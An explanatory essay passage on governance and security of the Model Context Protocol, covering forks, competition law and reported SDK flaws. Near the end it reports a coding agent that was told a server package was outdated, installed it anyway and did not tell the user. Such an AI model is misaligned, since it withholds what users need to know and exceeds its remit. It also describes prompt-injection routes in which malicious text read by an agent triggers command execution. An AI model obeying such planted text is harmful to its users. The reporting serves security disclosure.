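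A new company can build an MCP client without asking Anthropic, but it may need Anthropic's permission to run Claude in it. *AI Neutrality* (2026) argues that model providers have a "kill switch" over customers who become competitors. It cites Anthropic's decision to block xAI, a rival model maker, from using Claude through the code editor Cursor. MCP makes it easier for a blocked customer to replace Claude with another model, but how much this helps depends on whether a comparable model is available from a company that doesn't also see the customer as a rival.

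### Why forking a protocol seldom helps

OpenAI's *Agentic AI Foundation* promised that no single company would control the direction of AGENTS.md. The right to fork helps enforce such promises, but network effects make the threat of a fork much weaker for a protocol.

Suppose 20 clients and 10,000 servers use MCP, which allows 200,000 pairings (20 × 10,000). If two clients and 500 servers switch to a new, incompatible version, that version allows only 1,000 pairings (2 × 500). Even if it is better designed, each client that switched can reach 95% fewer servers, 500 instead of 10,000.

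Developers of the breakaway clients could support both versions to stay compatible with all 10,000 servers, but they would have to do the work twice and keep following changes made by the people they wanted to escape.

A fork is a more realistic threat from a company that already has many users. If the maker of a very popular client adds its own features, server developers have a reason to support them. OpenAI did something like this with its Apps SDK. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, explains that the SDK worked with MCP servers but added poorly documented client requirements that OpenAI didn't intend other companies to implement. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed on a common standard, MCP Apps. A small company publishing the same additions would have had much less influence on the result.

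Network effects matter less for AGENTS.md and Agent Skills, because a client can load a second file format with little extra work and neither format depends on a reply from another company's system. A fork is therefore a more useful remedy for these projects, although it could bring back the duplicate files that the common formats were meant to replace.

### What public decisions leave out

Nalley says the foundation's job is to make sure that agent technologies develop "transparently and collaboratively" rather than under a few companies' proprietary control. Outsiders can read MCP proposals and watch the AAIF's Technical Committee, which makes it harder for a maintainer to favour an employer unnoticed.

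But companies make many important decisions about their products in private. A few days before it donated MCP, Anthropic released a feature that helps its models search large collections of tools, and added it to its own software rather than to the protocol. Asimov's Addendum doubts that Anthropic meant to disadvantage anyone, but warns that MCP could work better in one company's products than in others if such choices became common. The protocol's public record would not show this happening.

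### Opening one layer to sell the next

Critics also argue that companies give away one layer of technology to increase demand for another. If connecting tools to models is free, customers have more reason to pay for models. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of AI software donations, observes that companies celebrate the public benefits in press releases, while the commercial incentives are often hidden.

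Asimov's Addendum cites Android as a warning. Anyone can use the basic operating system, but phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install Google's other apps. Many apps from other developers relied on Google's services, so phones without those services were hard to sell. The European Union fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its conduct. Google's power came from the products that went with Android, and the open code did little to limit that power.

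For agents, the equivalent could be a package of model, client, tools and cloud service. Developers used to run the agent loop on their own machines and send each request to a model provider. In March 2025 OpenAI launched its Responses API, which can run the loop on OpenAI's servers with OpenAI's own web and file search. Google later released a similar service. An outside MCP tool requires a round trip between the provider's server and another company's, so the provider's own tools can be faster. A developer who chooses them for speed will find it harder to leave.

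The best answer to this argument is that MCP servers can run anywhere. A provider could remove most of the delay by hosting outside companies' servers next to its agents, but none of the major providers offered this when Asimov's Addendum published its article in December 2025. The comparison with Android is also limited, because Google required phone makers to take its apps as a package, whereas MCP's licence doesn't require anyone to use Claude.

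Another objection is that the same companies pay for the foundation, make the leading clients and train the models. Zemlin argues that a dominant product isn't necessarily a problem. He cites Kubernetes as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control" (TechCrunch, quoted in Asimov's Addendum).

The history of Kubernetes partly supports him, because Google's rivals built large businesses on it and won elections to its leadership. But Google didn't control the main alternatives to its own cloud, and no company had a permanent veto over the committee's choices. MCP has two Lead Maintainers from one company, who hold their posts for life and can veto changes. Surtani shares some of the critics' fears. In Capital Brief's *Meet the Sydneysider brokering peace talks between Anthropic and OpenAI*, he describes AI "controlled by a few companies" as the worst possible outcome.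 He and the critics disagree mainly about whether a foundation funded by those companies can prevent it.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, but it lets them develop technical standards together. Meetings about a standard give rivals an opportunity to collude in these ways, so Model Context Protocol's *Antitrust Policy* (2025), in force since 29 September 2025, applies to every meeting where competitors may be present.

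Participants may not discuss their companies' prices, costs, market shares, bids or plans for particular products. They must follow an agenda, insist on accurate minutes, and leave if a discussion breaks the rules and continues after they protest. Linux Foundation Europe has a policy with much of the same wording, so MCP was using standard foundation rules more than two months before Anthropic donated it.

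The policy also protects companies that don't want to use MCP. Participants may not agree to stop one another from adopting a different standard, and they may not try to prevent anyone from selling a product that doesn't conform. The project can't promote standard licence or sales terms either. Technical participation must be open to everyone who follows the project's rules.

These limits affect safety as well as competition. MCP requires a client to get the user's consent. If a client ignores this rule, participants can't organise a campaign to keep it off the market, though an individual company can still refuse to connect to it. Because participants can't discuss product plans, the project's public meetings also can't cover some of the decisions that affect users most, such as what a client will do by default.

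The policy governs what competitors do together. The Android case was about one company's use of its own market power, which a foundation's meeting rules can't prevent. If a model provider required people to use its client or tools to get access to its model, a competition authority would have to deal with it.

### One design, many vulnerable products

A shared standard also carries a risk, because a flaw in its official software can reach every product built on that software. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported such a flaw in MCP.

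When an MCP client starts a server on the user's computer, it gives MCP's official SDK a command to run, such as `python weather_server.py`. Some products let people add servers through a web form or a settings file and pass the command to the SDK without checking it. An attacker who can change that entry can make the product run a different command, such as one that copies private data.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces the problem to official SDKs in several programming languages. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten vulnerable products. In the code editor Windsurf, malicious text that the agent read could start the attack without any user action. By the time OX published its findings, the makers of three of the ten products had released fixes.

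The title's figure of 200,000 servers is an upper estimate, and a download doesn't necessarily lead to a vulnerable product. OX also sells software that detects the problem. But the ten examples show that many developers made the same mistake with the same SDKs.

#### The response

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs to run only approved commands, or only commands a developer had declared in advance. Anthropic declined and, according to OX, called the behaviour "expected" and considered developers responsible for checking what users enter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reported the refusal as Anthropic's decision, although the company had donated MCP four months earlier. The new owner of the name and repository appears to have played no public part in the dispute.

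Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar view of local servers. It explains that a malicious server can already run any code once the client has started it, so the SDK doesn't try to protect the client. Anyone who wants to isolate a server has to do so separately.

This position is reasonable for servers that a user has chosen to run, but less convincing for OX's cases, in which a third party changes the command before the server starts. A safer default in the SDK could have protected products whose developers hadn't thought of this risk.

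OX's proposed list of approved commands wouldn't have fully solved the problem. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had such a list, and the researchers got around it with `npx`, a common command that can download and run almost any package. Allowing only commands declared in advance would be stricter, but it could break products that are meant to let users add any server they like.

MCP now has a Security Interest Group, whose topics include isolating local servers and helping researchers reach the right maintainers, according to the Model Context Protocol project. SDK maintainers also check whether a flaw reported in one SDK affects the others, so that they can release the fixes together.

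#### A fix can spread quickly too

The problem spread through shared software, and a fix could have spread the same way. If the maintainers had accepted OX's request, they could have made a safer default available to most developers almost as quickly as the July 2026 revision was, which the main SDKs supported on release day. Because they didn't, OX had to make more than 30 disclosures to individual projects.

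The July revision removed some shared risks and added others. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), summarising an analysis by the internet company Akamai, reports that the revision stopped servers from sending unprompted questions, but that clients now hold session information that servers used to keep, and an attacker may be able to alter it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the changes moved responsibility for security from the protocol to the developers who use it.

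Those developers also make their own mistakes. In November 2026 the company Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in MCP software, including one that let its researchers bypass checks in a server made by Amazon Web Services. Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen told Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, that most came from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol. Hen also praised Anthropic for handing MCP to an independent foundation. Separate, incompatible connections would probably have had many such flaws too, but an attacker would have had to learn a different system for each one.

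#### Servers that nobody will fix

Some flaws remain because nobody maintains the software any longer. Anthropic's early example servers can still be downloaded, although the maintainers archived them in May 2025. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them. The worst could let malicious text on a web page make a browser tool run any command on the developer's computer.

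The maintainers closed the report as out of scope and said no fix would come from that repository, but they offered to look into adding a warning to the package. Since July 2025, developers and automated systems have downloaded the outdated packages in Glow Labs' count more than 17.3 million times, though the researchers have seen no attacks that use the flaws.

Agents make some of these installations. Glow Labs studied sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated server. In 98% of them, the user hadn't named the package, and the name appears to have come from the model's training data. This happened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and in several companies' clients. In one session the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was outdated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

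Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow suggests that clients could refuse to install such servers, but this would work only if every client maker did it. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. The package owners could protect everyone who still uses the servers by repairing the code, but that is the only remedy the maintainers have ruled out.
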